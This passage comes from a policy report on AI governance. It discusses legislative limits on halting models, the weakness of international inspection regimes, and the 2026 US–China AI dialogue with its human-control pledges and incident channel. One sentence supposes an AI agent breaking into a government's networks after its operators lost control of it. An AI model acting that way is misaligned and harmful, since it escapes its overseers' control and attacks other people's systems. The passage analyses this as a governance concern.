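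A legislature could reduce the delay by letting an agency stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge to confirm any longer order. It could also require several bodies to agree before the government deployed a dangerous capability for military or police use. Neither rule would help much if one party controlled all the bodies involved and the judges deferred to the president, as the D.C. Circuit majority largely did.

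An international body could, in principle, bind countries that do not trust one another. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. But the agency could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002, announced the following month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors of AI could find a large data centre but would have much more trouble finding a stolen copy of a model. They would also need the United States and China to let them in.

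### What the US–China talks have produced

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments expected the next exchange in or by November.

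Before travelling to Shenzhen for that exchange, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded that in writing. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is much less definite. A person who approves a computer's list of targets every few seconds is involved, in a sense,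 but exercises little judgement.

The incident channel may be more useful, because a government that saw an AI agent breaking into its networks could ask whether the other government had lost control of the agent before treating the intrusion as an attack. But the channel would not reveal an incident that one side chose to hide. The announced terms include no shared limits on models and no inspections, and Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
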